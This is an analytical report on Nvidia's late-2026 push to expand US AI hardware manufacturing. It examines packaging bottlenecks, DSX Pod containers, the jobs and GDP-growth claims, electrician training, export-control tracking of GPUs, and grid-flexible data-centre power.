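Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one module, with far finer connections than a circuit board allows. In *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that a shortage of packaging capacity has at times limited Nvidia's shipments more than a shortage of wafers. Most of that capacity is in Asia, so a wafer made in Arizona generally has to cross the Pacific to be packaged and then return. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a campus in Arizona that could make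 the trip unnecessary. As of 2025, it planned to start production there in early 2028.

Even then, Amkor would probably have to import substrates, the small multilayer boards that connect a packaged chip to the server. Nvidia's recent deals are expanding substrate production in Asia. Kinsus plans to increase the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia in Taoyuan, Taiwan, by more than 3.5 times. It expects production to begin in the second half of 2027 and the full capacity to be ready a year later.

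The United States is stronger at making the parts that go around the chips. Corning makes optical fibre there, and Lumentum makes the lasers and other devices that send data through it. Texas Instruments makes analogue chips, including ones that regulate a server's power supply. The energy technology company SLB builds modular data-centre equipment and cooling systems in Louisiana. Crusoe, which builds AI data centres, makes switchgear and copper conductors in Oklahoma. Final assembly takes place in Texas, where Wistron already makes computing systems in Fort Worth and Foxconn has a campus in Houston.

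A customer that needs a system assembled in the United States can therefore ask for one. But American assembly gives little protection against a disruption in Taiwan, because a factory in Texas cannot finish a rack without the packaged chips.

### The factories on Nvidia's list

The job figures below and the investments by Micron and Texas Instruments come from IT之家's *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026), a Chinese report on the December announcement. The other investments and most of the dates come from the companies' earlier announcements. A dash means Nvidia's list gives no figure or date.

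| Company | Place | Investment | Jobs | First announced | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Phoenix, Arizona | $165 billion for the whole site (2025 plan) | 6,000 in the first three fabs | May 2020 | First fab producing; next two building |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona | $7 billion (2025 plan) | Over 3,500 | November 2023 | Building |
| Micron | Idaho, New York and Virginia | Over $250 billion | Over 90,000 | 2022 for the new fabs in Idaho and New York | Virginia producing; Idaho and New York building |
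| Texas Instruments | Texas and Utah | Over $60 billion | Over 60,000 | June 2025 as a plan for seven fabs; some fabs earlier | Some fabs producing, others building or planned |
| Corning | Three new US plants | — | Over 3,000 | By July 2026 | Planned |
| Lumentum | Greensboro, North Carolina | — | Over 400, kept or created | 2026 | In preparation |
| Wistron | Fort Worth, Texas | — | Over 500 so far | April 2025 | Producing |
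| SLB | Shreveport, Louisiana | — | Nearly 1,800 employees | — | Producing |
| Crusoe | Brighton, Colorado, and Tulsa, Oklahoma | — | Over 200 expected in Brighton; over 300 employees in Tulsa | — | Tulsa producing; Brighton in preparation |
| Foxconn | Houston, Texas | — | — | April 2025 for AI systems; December 2026 for containers | Containers planned for early 2027 |

The companies' job figures cannot be added together because Wistron's and SLB's count existing employees, while Micron's and Texas Instruments' are forecasts that include jobs at other companies. The figures also do not explain Nvidia's headline estimate of 300,000 manufacturing jobs, which is based on total US data-centre investment in 2026.

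Micron and Texas Instruments account for $310 billion of planned investment, but neither is building only for Nvidia. Micron's memory also goes into phones and PCs, and Texas Instruments sells many of its chips to carmakers and industrial companies. Both would need new fabs even if Nvidia bought from someone else.

#### Nvidia's software in the factories

Nvidia also supplies some of these companies with software. Wistron used a digital twin, a detailed computer model of its Fort Worth plant, to check the layout of the assembly lines and how people work on them. In quality control, a study that used to take 15 hours now takes seconds, IT之家 reports. For this, Wistron uses PhysicsNeMo, Nvidia's framework for training AI models to approximate physical simulations. Such a model usually learns from many full simulations, so the reported time probably excludes days of preparation. The method is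 worthwhile when engineers often repeat similar studies.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, reports that its materials simulations run up to ten times as fast with CUDA-X as on CPUs alone. Nvidia's claim for the Vera RTX Pro server is also a comparison with CPUs alone.

### What was new, and who pays

The main manufacturing news in December was that Foxconn would be the first to build Nvidia's DSX Pod containers, in Houston. The training programmes were also new. The plans of TSMC, Amkor, Micron and Texas Instruments predate December, although some of the amounts have grown. In June 2025, for example, Micron put its US investment at about $200 billion.

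Nvidia's clearest payment for an American factory is its $1.5 billion prepayment to Amkor, which the companies announced on 23 July. The prepayment is about a fifth of what Amkor planned in 2025 to spend on the Peoria campus. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agreement also covers joint development of packaging and testing methods.

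Nvidia is prepaying Amkor for later work, not buying a share in the factory. The prepayment helps Amkor finance the building and normally gives Nvidia a claim on part of the capacity. If the campus opens late, Nvidia's money is tied up for longer. Other chip companies that need packaging in Arizona may find less capacity available.

Nvidia has also put money into optics. In March it agreed to invest $2 billion in Lumentum, and its deal with Corning includes warrants, which give it the right to buy shares. Its commitments abroad are larger. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billions of dollars for six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optics, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. In June Nvidia said it invested $150 billion a year in Taiwan, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia DSX gives infrastructure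 builds a formula to create AI factories* (2026). Most of that is presumably spending on products from Taiwanese manufacturers, so it is not comparable with the cost of a factory, but it does show that most of the supply chain is still in Taiwan.

### The "up to $500 billion"

Nvidia first announced this target in April 2025. It planned to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years, with TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor and the Taiwanese packaging company SPIL. The December announcement repeats the amount. If the original period still applies, it ends in spring 2029.

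The figure is the value of the goods, not the cost of the factories. At the Washington conference in October 2025, Huang mentioned a separate $500 billion in orders for Blackwell and Rubin systems through 2026.

Nvidia has not explained how it counts products made only partly in the United States. Suppose Foxconn assembles a rack in Houston that sells for $5 million and contains $4 million of imported parts. Counting the full price would add $5 million to the total, but only $1 million of the value comes from work in the United States. If Nvidia counts this way, it could reach the target while the most valuable steps stay in Asia.

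No public total exists for what the partners have produced so far, so nobody outside the companies can say how close they are to the target. Takahashi reports from Buck's briefing that Foxconn will build nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month in Houston, or about 6,000 a year. At an assumed $5 million each, they would be worth about $30 billion a year. The target requires an average of $125 billion a year, so Houston alone would need almost 17 years to reach it at that rate. Wistron's output and other products would have to supply the rest, or production would have to grow quickly.

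The target has become less ambitious as Nvidia has grown. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, it sells $500 billion worth of products in about 14 months, and $125 billion is 29% of a year's sales. Nvidia could therefore meet the target and still make most of its products abroad. The words "up to" also mean it has promised no minimum.

### What a DSX Pod contains

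A DSX Pod is a container with a small AI data centre inside. 郑 (2026) reports in *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间* that Nvidia presented the design in Berlin on 21 October, six weeks before the Washington conference. Each pod holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks with their network, cooling and electrical equipment, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). Together, the racks contain 504 GPUs and 252 CPUs.

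In a conventional project, the racks arrive at a finished building, where technicians install them, connect the cables and cooling pipes, and test the system in stages. The Pod's manufacturer does most of this in its factory, where workers install the racks and pipes in a container and test everything together before shipping it, while the customer prepares the site. Factory teams can repeat the same work under controlled conditions, so they should make fewer mistakes, and the project should need fewer specialists on site.

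Nvidia supplies the tested design for the Pods, while its partners manufacture, adapt, install and support the containers, according to its technical description (NVIDIA, 2026). ServerNews reports 17 partners, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Schneider Electric and Vertiv, with deliveries from early 2027. US customers may therefore have a choice of suppliers, though Foxconn is the first to announce US production.

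Foxconn showed its version in Taipei in October. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026) describes the product as part of a move from making computers to delivering whole data-centre systems. Because the work is divided, a cooling pipe that leaks after the journey could be the fault of the design, the factory, the transport or the installation. The buyer's contract should therefore make one company responsible for the container until it passes a test on site.

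IDC analysts cited by ServerNews see three uses for the Pod: government projects that need physically separate equipment, small systems for special tasks, and computing near the source of the data. Nvidia is also targeting customers who want to add hundreds of megawatts quickly. The case for the Pod is less obvious at that size, because a company with a large hall can share cooling, spare parts and staff among many more racks.

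#### What the 14 days leave out

Nvidia says a Pod can be running in "as little as 14 days" instead of about six months. Takahashi's account of the briefing gives both numbers without the main condition, which Nvidia's NVIDIA product page does include: the site has to be ready. By then the owner must have:

- found the land and obtained the permits
- secured enough electricity, which can take years
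- laid the foundations and brought in the data lines
- installed equipment outside the containers to supply power and carry the heat away.

Power needs particular attention because the Pod takes direct current at 800 volts, while most existing AI data centres distribute alternating current, as Nvidia acknowledges in *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. The company has a separate power rack that converts the current inside an existing hall. The owner of an older site should ask who will supply the conversion equipment for a container, where it will stand, and whether the price includes it.

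The 14 days also exclude manufacturing, shipping and any waiting list. Suppose a site takes 18 months to prepare and a conventional installation adds six, for a total of 24. If the Pods have arrived by the time the site is ready, the total falls to about 18.5 months, a saving of 23%. That is still valuable, because expensive chips earn nothing until they are installed. But if the Pods arrive four months late, most of the saving is lost.

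The 14-day figure is still a design goal and a best case, because no customer has received a Pod from regular production. Nvidia also has not tied it to a particular number of containers. A company could ask for a fixed date by which the whole system must run a real workload, with a penalty for delay.

*Nvidia's AI factory to slash deployment time* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a claim that the liquid-cooled Pods save 54 million litres of water a day. A buyer can use this figure only if they know the size of the site and the cooling system being replaced. The local climate also matters, because some liquid-cooled sites still evaporate water outdoors to remove heat.

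### How long a one-gigawatt site would take to supply

The answer depends on what the gigawatt includes. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit of 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks, that needs 5 megawatts in total. That is 312.5 kilowatts per rack, including each rack's share of the other equipment. Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, which is a reasonable estimate of the rack's own maximum draw.

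| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Racks needed | Time at 500 racks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The racks and the equipment that supports them | 312.5 kW | 3,200 | 6.4 months |
| The racks alone | 227 kW | About 4,400 | 8.8 months |

The first row is closer to what people usually mean by a one-gigawatt site. That site would hold about 230,000 GPUs in 457 Pods. Houston's planned output would fill about 71 Pods a month, so a customer who bought every rack would wait more than six months for the last one. A customer who got a quarter of the output would wait more than two years. To install all the Pods within 14 days, workers would have to put 33 into operation every day.

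The site can start work before the last delivery. If the racks arrive at a steady rate and Foxconn sends each Pod as soon as it is full, the first Pods can start work within weeks. On average, a rack would arrive after 3.2 months. This early start is an advantage of containers, provided the owner can also bring power and cooling into service in stages.

Houston's full output would supply about 1.9 gigawatts of such sites a year. It is unclear whether all 500 racks a month are meant for Pods or some are for ordinary data centres. The rate is also only a plan, and it depends on steps outside Texas. If packaging in Asia yields enough GPU modules for only 300 racks a month, Foxconn can finish only 300, and supplying the one-gigawatt site would take 10.7 months.

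## Weighing the jobs and growth figures given to Washington

Nvidia presented five economic figures in Washington and gave a source for only one. In its release on manufacturing, Nvidia links its estimate of more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Buck gave the other four figures at a press briefing, and Takahashi's account of it mentions no study supporting them.

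Jobs are the industry's main argument for data centres, which are currently unpopular. Bernstein and Bloom (2026) report in *The Data Center Pause We Need* that over two-thirds of Americans oppose new ones in their communities. They want construction paused so that builders, unions and communities can negotiate agreements. Unions and construction trade groups warn that such pauses would endanger thousands of jobs.

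| Nvidia's figure | What it measures | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Over 300,000 manufacturing jobs | Jobs that investment in 2026 could support | A projection, not a count of new jobs |
| 5.5 million jobs | Probably all work that depends on data centres, however indirectly | Plausible only as a gross total |
| One million net new jobs since mid-2023 | Jobs gained minus jobs lost | Higher than independent evidence suggests |
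| $600 billion invested in 2026 | Spending on AI, without a clear definition | Plausible, perhaps low |
| 25% of GDP growth in 2025 | AI investment's share of one year's growth | Within a very wide range of estimates |

### How economists count jobs

When a company builds a data centre, the electricians who wire it have direct jobs. The factory workers who make the cables have indirect jobs. Both groups spend their wages, and the cooks and shop assistants who serve them have induced jobs. Economists estimate indirect and induced jobs from tables of what each industry buys from the others and what households spend. If a project has 1,000 direct jobs, 1,500 indirect and 1,500 induced, the total is 4,000 and the multiplier is 4.

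That total is gross. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 electricians left hospital projects that could not replace them. The project would still have 1,000 direct jobs, but the net gain would be 600. Jobs described as "supported" are usually counted gross and can include jobs that existed before the project. "Created" should mean jobs that would not exist without the project, so the economist also has to estimate what employment would have been without it.

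Job figures also depend on how long each job lasts. *Data center investment could create half a million jobs, report says* (Chalfant, 2025) describes a study for the ALFA Institute, a technology policy group led by former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy. The study estimates that $100 billion of construction over five years would create 500,000 jobs, directly and indirectly, or one for every $200,000. If it counts each year of work as a separate job, as many such studies do, only 100,000 people would be at work at any one time.

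### $2 million for each manufacturing job

Nvidia describes the 300,000 jobs in three ways. The body of the release says that projected data centre investment in 2026 "could support" them. The summary at the top says Nvidia and its suppliers are "contributing to" them. In Takahashi's account, Buck went further, saying that AI factories provide more than 300,000 Americans with jobs. The first version is the most careful, so it is the best one to use.

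Dividing $600 billion by 300,000 gives $2 million of investment per manufacturing job, ten times the ALFA study's amount per job. Much of the gap is due to Nvidia's figure excluding builders, technicians and everyone else outside manufacturing. The result suggests that data centres support few American factory jobs for the money. Investors also get buildings and computers they can use for years, so the $2 million is not the cost of creating each job. The two figures may also rest on different investment totals.

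Imports explain much of the low number. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) assumes that 75% of the extra spending on data centres goes on imports. At that rate, only $150 billion of the $600 billion would stay in the United States, or $500,000 per manufacturing job.

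The jobs also depend on continued investment. If companies ordered half as many data centres next year, their suppliers would need far fewer workers, even though the existing ones would all still be running.

### 5.5 million supported, one million new

Buck's 5.5 million cannot be the number of people who work in data centres. CBS News reports roughly 4,000 existing US data centres, which would need to average almost 1,400 staff each. Even very large sites employ only a few hundred.

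The figure may come from a series that the industry commissioned from the accounting firm PwC. Construction Owners' *AI and data centers boost jobs industry growth* gives PwC's totals as 2.9 million jobs in 2017 and 4.7 million in 2023. At the same growth rate, the total would reach 5.5 million in 2025. Construction Owners calls these jobs direct, but they almost certainly include indirect and induced ones. Many of these workers would have had other jobs without the data centres.

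The claim of one million net new jobs is more ambitious, because "net" means that job losses have been subtracted. Furman's simulation gives a rough check. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the data centre boom had lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point, and that the boom and the rise in share prices together had lowered it by 0.3 points. In a labour force of about 170 million, those reductions equal about 170,000 and 510,000 people. His simulation starts a year later than Buck's period and leaves out jobs companies gain or lose by using AI, so it cannot rule out a million.

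Other research does not support the claim either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, describes the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers. Supporters are more positive. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* argues that the construction boom is creating lasting blue-collar jobs, and finds no evidence that AI has reduced wages or total employment. But finding no net loss of jobs is much weaker than showing a net gain of a million. To support that figure, Nvidia would have to publish its method, including its estimate of employment without AI.

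### Who works in a finished data centre

Building a data center employs far more people than running it. Bahar and Wright, in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, give the example of Meta's site in Papillion, Nebraska, which cost more than $2.5 billion and employed over 1,300 construction workers at the peak, but has created just over 300 permanent jobs. That is about $8 million per permanent job. Salon (2026) reports that many builders have to find other work once a site is finished, though some project agreements secure them good wages, pensions and training during construction.

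The best evidence on local jobs comes from a study of about 1,500 data centres by the same two economists, which Brookings summarises in *New evidence on data center employment effects*. The economists compared places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Companies tend to choose areas that are already growing, so a simple comparison with other areas would attribute to the data centre growth that had begun before it arrived.

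In areas with their first large data centre, employment in data processing rose by 56% over ten years. Few people worked in the sector to begin with, so the increase was roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5%. Sites that cloud companies run for themselves also brought telecommunications jobs, but buildings that landlords rent out to other companies did not.

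These results could still change, partly because the study has only 52 cancelled projects for comparison. In an earlier draft from May, which used about 770 data centres and a different method, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that total private employment rose by 4 to 5%. In a county with 50,000 private jobs, that would be 2,000 to 2,500 jobs, more than ten times the current estimate. A local official given a jobs forecast should therefore ask which areas it used for comparison and how many of the jobs will remain after construction.

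### Is $600 billion right?

Buck's investment figure is, if anything, low. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet's combined capital spending will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026. Furman puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP.

Neither figure covers only AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that the companies' totals include other investment and leave out some of the data centres they lease. To address this, Furman counts only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. Buck's $600 billion lies between the narrow and the broad figure.

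### A quarter of growth, or almost none

GDP measures production inside a country. If a company in Ohio buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Work done in Ohio on the building that houses the server does add to GDP.

Estimates of AI's share of growth differ mainly because some economists subtract these imports and others do not. The table draws on Lichtenberg's *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025), S&P Global's *Data center investment moves macro needle*, TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), which reports Soto and colleagues' results. The figures from MRB Partners, an investment research firm, come from Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing* (2026), an unsigned comparison that needs checking against the original.

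| Estimate by | Period | AI or technology investment's share | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | 92% of GDP growth | No |
| S&P Global | Early 2025 | 80% of growth in private domestic demand | No |
| MRB Partners | 2025 | About 40% of GDP growth | No |
| MRB Partners | 2025 | 20 to 25% of GDP growth | Yes |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" | Yes |
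| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | About 35% of GDP growth (0.73 of 2.1 percentage points) | Yes, for computers and parts |

Nvidia's 25% matches the upper end of MRB's adjusted range and may come from it. Both Nvidia's estimate and Hatzius's are defensible, and the choice of period can change the answer as much as the choice of method. Soto and colleagues find that the contribution varies considerably from quarter to quarter because imports vary. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *AI-related imports prove to be drag on US growth* (2026), purchases of foreign chips helped keep growth below expectations.

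#### Why 25% and 0.3% can both be right

Furman's November estimate can't be compared directly with Nvidia's, although it looks much smaller. He calculates that the data centre boom has raised GDP, the size of the whole economy, by about 0.3%. Nvidia's number is a share of one year's growth.

Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 102 in a year, and data centres account for 0.5 of the 2 points, or 25% of growth. Without them, interest rates might have been lower, and people might have built enough extra houses to add 0.2 points. The economy would then have reached 101.7 rather than 101.5, so the data centres would have raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

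Furman similarly compared the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its old trend, using a Federal Reserve model with 284 equations. The extra spending was worth 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. In the model, the central bank also responds to the extra demand by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment. Adding the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, doubles the effect to about 0.6%.

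Furman warns that this is only one model, and he leaves out productivity gains from AI, which he thinks have begun but are still small. In the model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second if the boom and the stock market gains disappeared. University of Hawaiʻi News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) likewise reports an analysis that predicts slower growth without AI, but no recession.

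Furman's data give less support to Buck's statement that AI is "reindustrializing America". Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell by 22% over the past year. AI did not necessarily cause the decline, but a general industrial revival should have increased that spending.

Groups with opposite views on trade agree that the AI boom relies on foreign equipment. The Cato Institute, which favours free trade, points out that servers and other AI equipment enter the country almost tariff-free, largely because of an exemption President Trump granted in 2025. The Coalition for Prosperous America complains in *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* that the United States still imports more than 95% of its servers. Cheap imports lower the cost of building data centres, but they also limit how much that construction adds to American production and factory employment.

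### Training for electricians and students

Nvidia's training plans address a shortage of skilled labour, which CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes as a limit on data centre construction, alongside chips and power. Liquid-cooled racks need people who can work with coolant pipes and high currents as well as network cables.

| Partner | Plan | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | Specialised data centre training for qualified electricians | About 6,000 in the first year |
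| The same union branch | Basic course for apprentices | About 2,400 |
| Adaptive Construction Solutions | Nvidia courses within registered apprenticeships, with credentials earned on the job | Not given |
| Alcorn State, Delaware State, Houston City College, Miami Dade College, Miles College and North Carolina A&T | Trials of Nvidia courses for students and, at some colleges, working adults | Not given |
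| Nvidia's own certification | Two certificates covering power, cooling, rack installation and cabling | Not given |

The numbers of places come from IT之家, which also reports Nvidia's statement that its earlier programmes have reached nearly 250,000 people in the United States. Neither IT之家's account nor Nvidia's summary gives a budget. For comparison, CSIS notes that in 2025 Google announced a $10 million grant for training electricians.

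The 6,000 electricians are already qualified, so the course will give them new skills but will not increase the number of electricians. The apprentices will increase it later, but they had entered the trade before Nvidia offered a course. A larger increase would require more apprenticeships. A college considering joining should ask who pays for equipment and teachers after the trial, and whether employers other than Nvidia's partners recognise the certificates.

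### What Nvidia wanted from Congress

The day before Huang's closed-door testimony, Nvidia published a statement on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia now says it has "confidence in Congress" to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and how many. It wants lawmakers to adjust those limits as technology advances, and it wants customers in the United States and allied countries to get the best chips first.

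*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift for Nvidia, which previously opposed tighter controls. The shift is limited, because the statement contains no request for a complete ban, and a request to "adapt" the rules as technology advances could allow Nvidia to sell older chips as newer ones appear.

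Nvidia also supports a law to back up the remote access rules that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still rent one over the internet from a data centre in another country. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Nvidia says it is applying the remote access rules worldwide.

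Smuggling, in which the chips themselves travel to China, is a separate problem. The Megaspeed investigation and reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China made it urgent for the company to show that it can trace its products. Its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. A new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, and so can raise concerns with the board without going through Huang. Nvidia had not filled the post by the end of November.

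### What Fleet Intelligence can and cannot detect

Fleet Intelligence is free software that Nvidia introduced in 2025. It shows customers where their GPUs are and whether they work properly, and uses cryptography to verify each one. Customers can use the results in BIS audits. Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia had already begun to tighten its terms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

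The software estimates a GPU's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the GPU is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply from a GPU in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance because a busy network can also cause it.

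The cryptographic check should make it harder for another computer in Singapore to answer in the GPU's place. But a smuggler can disconnect the GPU. Nvidia would then know that the GPU had stopped responding but wouldn't know where it was, and someone would have to visit the site. Nvidia says it will continue such visits after delivery.

The software still monitors only just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Foxconn's Houston campus would put into racks in three months at its planned rate. The new requirement also leaves out companies that buy servers for their own use, and a shell company could pose as one. A GPU's location doesn't show who is renting it, so cloud providers also have to check their customers' identities and owners to enforce the remote access rules.

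Nvidia's partners have mixed feelings about the changes. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worries about "vilifying an entire region". He still supports the safeguards if they get chips to the right people, and would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. Nvidia has not said that installing it will help. A company planning a data centre in one of the five countries would therefore be safer getting its licence before committing to an opening date.

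## Powering data centres: the electricity grid, orbit and fusion

Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid can take years, even for a company that already has its chips and permits. In Washington, Nvidia offered three responses to the power shortage. Software that lowers a data centre's demand when the grid is strained could help sites that companies are planning now. Kyber Galaxy, a computer for satellites, is due to fly in late 2027 at the earliest. New simulation software may speed up fusion research, but fusion plants are unlikely to supply data centres before the 2030s.

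### Why a small cut can be worth a connection

Utilities have to build for the few hours a year when demand is highest. Suppose the lines into a district can carry 1,000 megawatts, and existing customers use 920 on the hottest afternoon. A new 100-megawatt data centre would overload the lines by 20 megawatts, so the utility would have to add capacity before connecting it. If the data centre agrees to cut its demand by 25 megawatts on such afternoons, the total is 995, and it can connect now and run at full power for the rest of the year.

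Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing US power stations could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%. The estimate leaves out bottlenecks in local lines, so customers may still be unable to connect in some places.

### How the software makes the cut

LeMagIT's *DSX : Nvidia veut faire des data centers IA de « bons citoyens »* (2026) describes DSX as software that manages a site's electrical power, its computing capacity and its AI jobs together. Nvidia calls the part that deals with the grid DSX Flex. A cut of this kind usually goes as follows:

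1. The utility or grid operator sends a request that states how many megawatts it needs, from when and for how long.
2. The site's software checks which jobs are running and how much delay their owners accept.
3. It slows, pauses or moves enough jobs to reach the target, and measures the result at the site's connection.
4. When the request ends, it restores the jobs gradually, so that the site does not cause a new peak.

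Computing jobs are only part of what a site can adjust. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance to Advance Flexible AI Data*, also lists discharging batteries and using the site's own generators. The methods differ mainly in speed:

| Method | Typical time to take effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge a battery | Under a second | It runs down within hours and has to recharge |
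| Lower the power limit of the GPUs | Seconds | Their jobs run more slowly |
| Pause a job | Seconds to minutes, because it has to save its progress | The site has to catch up later |
| Move a job to another site | Minutes | The other site needs spare GPUs and the same data |
| Start a generator | Seconds to minutes | Fuel, exhaust and the need for a permit |

Speed matters because strain on the grid can come without warning. Forecasters can predict a hot afternoon a day ahead, which leaves time to reschedule jobs. But if a large power station fails, the grid needs help within seconds, so batteries and power limits are more useful than moving jobs.

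Nvidia has begun to set standards for the batteries. *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint* (Vincent, 2026) describes a programme that tests battery and liquid-cooling systems against Nvidia's technical requirements. Suppliers include Hitachi Energy, Tesla and LG. The same stored energy cannot serve two purposes, so an owner who wants to use a battery for grid requests should ask whether it can also protect the site in a power cut.

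Another DSX product, MaxLPS, has a different aim. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as a way to get more computing from a fixed amount of power. A site with a 100-megawatt connection that normally draws 80 could use such software to run more GPUs and draw closer to 100. This does not relieve the grid when demand is high, such as on a hot afternoon.

### A 100-megawatt site that cuts a quarter

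By Supermicro's figure of 312.5 kilowatts per rack, including supporting equipment, a 100-megawatt site has room for 320 NVL72 racks, or 23,040 GPUs. Suppose the utility may ask for a 25% cut 20 times a year, for four hours each time. The site could divide the cut like this, with each line including its share of the cooling:

| Work | Normal power | Power during the cut | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
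| Answering users who are waiting | 40 MW | 40 MW | Nothing |
| Training models | 35 MW | 25 MW | The GPUs run at a lower power limit |
| Jobs without a close deadline, such as sorting an archive | 25 MW | 10 MW | The software pauses most of them |
| Total | 100 MW | 75 MW | |

When chips run below their maximum power, they lose proportionally less speed than power, because the last few percent of speed need a disproportionate amount of electricity. If the training jobs run 20% slower, each four-hour cut delays them by 48 minutes, which adds up to 16 hours over the year. The paused jobs lose more time, and the site needs some spare capacity to catch up.

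Over the year the site gives up 80 hours × 25 megawatts, or 2,000 megawatt-hours. That is 0.23% of the 876,000 megawatt-hours it would use at full power all year, so flexible data centres use almost as much energy as inflexible ones. Parker argues that getting more from existing infrastructure reduces the environmental impact per watt. The total impact can still rise if more data centres connect as a result.

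The cost is small compared with the value of an early connection. If each GPU earns $4 an hour and the site loses a quarter of its output during the cuts, it loses about $1.8 million a year. A full month of operation brings in about $67 million, so connecting one month earlier would make up for more than 35 years of cuts. These figures are revenues, not profits, and depend on every GPU having a paying customer, but the early connection would still be worth more than the cuts cost under much more cautious assumptions.

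A battery could cover the same cut without slowing any work. It would need to deliver 25 megawatts for four hours, or 100 megawatt-hours. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $25 million, nearly 14 times the annual revenue lost by slowing work. The battery makes more sense for a site that mostly answers users' requests, because such a site has few jobs to pause and its users are often busiest in the daytime, when the grid may also be strained.

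### What the trials have tested

The best-known trial took place at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Emerald AI, which makes software for this purpose, ran it with Nvidia, the research institute EPRI and two local utilities. The software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia GPUs over 15 minutes, held it 25% below normal for three hours, and then restored it without exceeding the original level.

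The researchers labelled each job with the slowdown its users would accept, from none to about half. The software kept the jobs within those limits, so work that could not wait ran normally while other work slowed. The result supports the method, but the 100-megawatt site in the example has 90 times as many GPUs as the test cluster, along with large pumps and power equipment that also have to adjust. Nvidia is an investor in Emerald AI, which wrote the software, so a buyer should also ask the utilities for their assessment.

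A better test would be to see how a whole site responds to requests to cut power over several summers. In October 2025, Nvidia and its partners announced such a site, a 96-megawatt data centre in Manassas, Virginia, that was due to open in the first half of 2026. NVIDIA (2026) says its latest work with energy companies helps AI data centres "adjust power demand to grid conditions", but its summary of the announcement reports no measured cut in power use at that site or any other.

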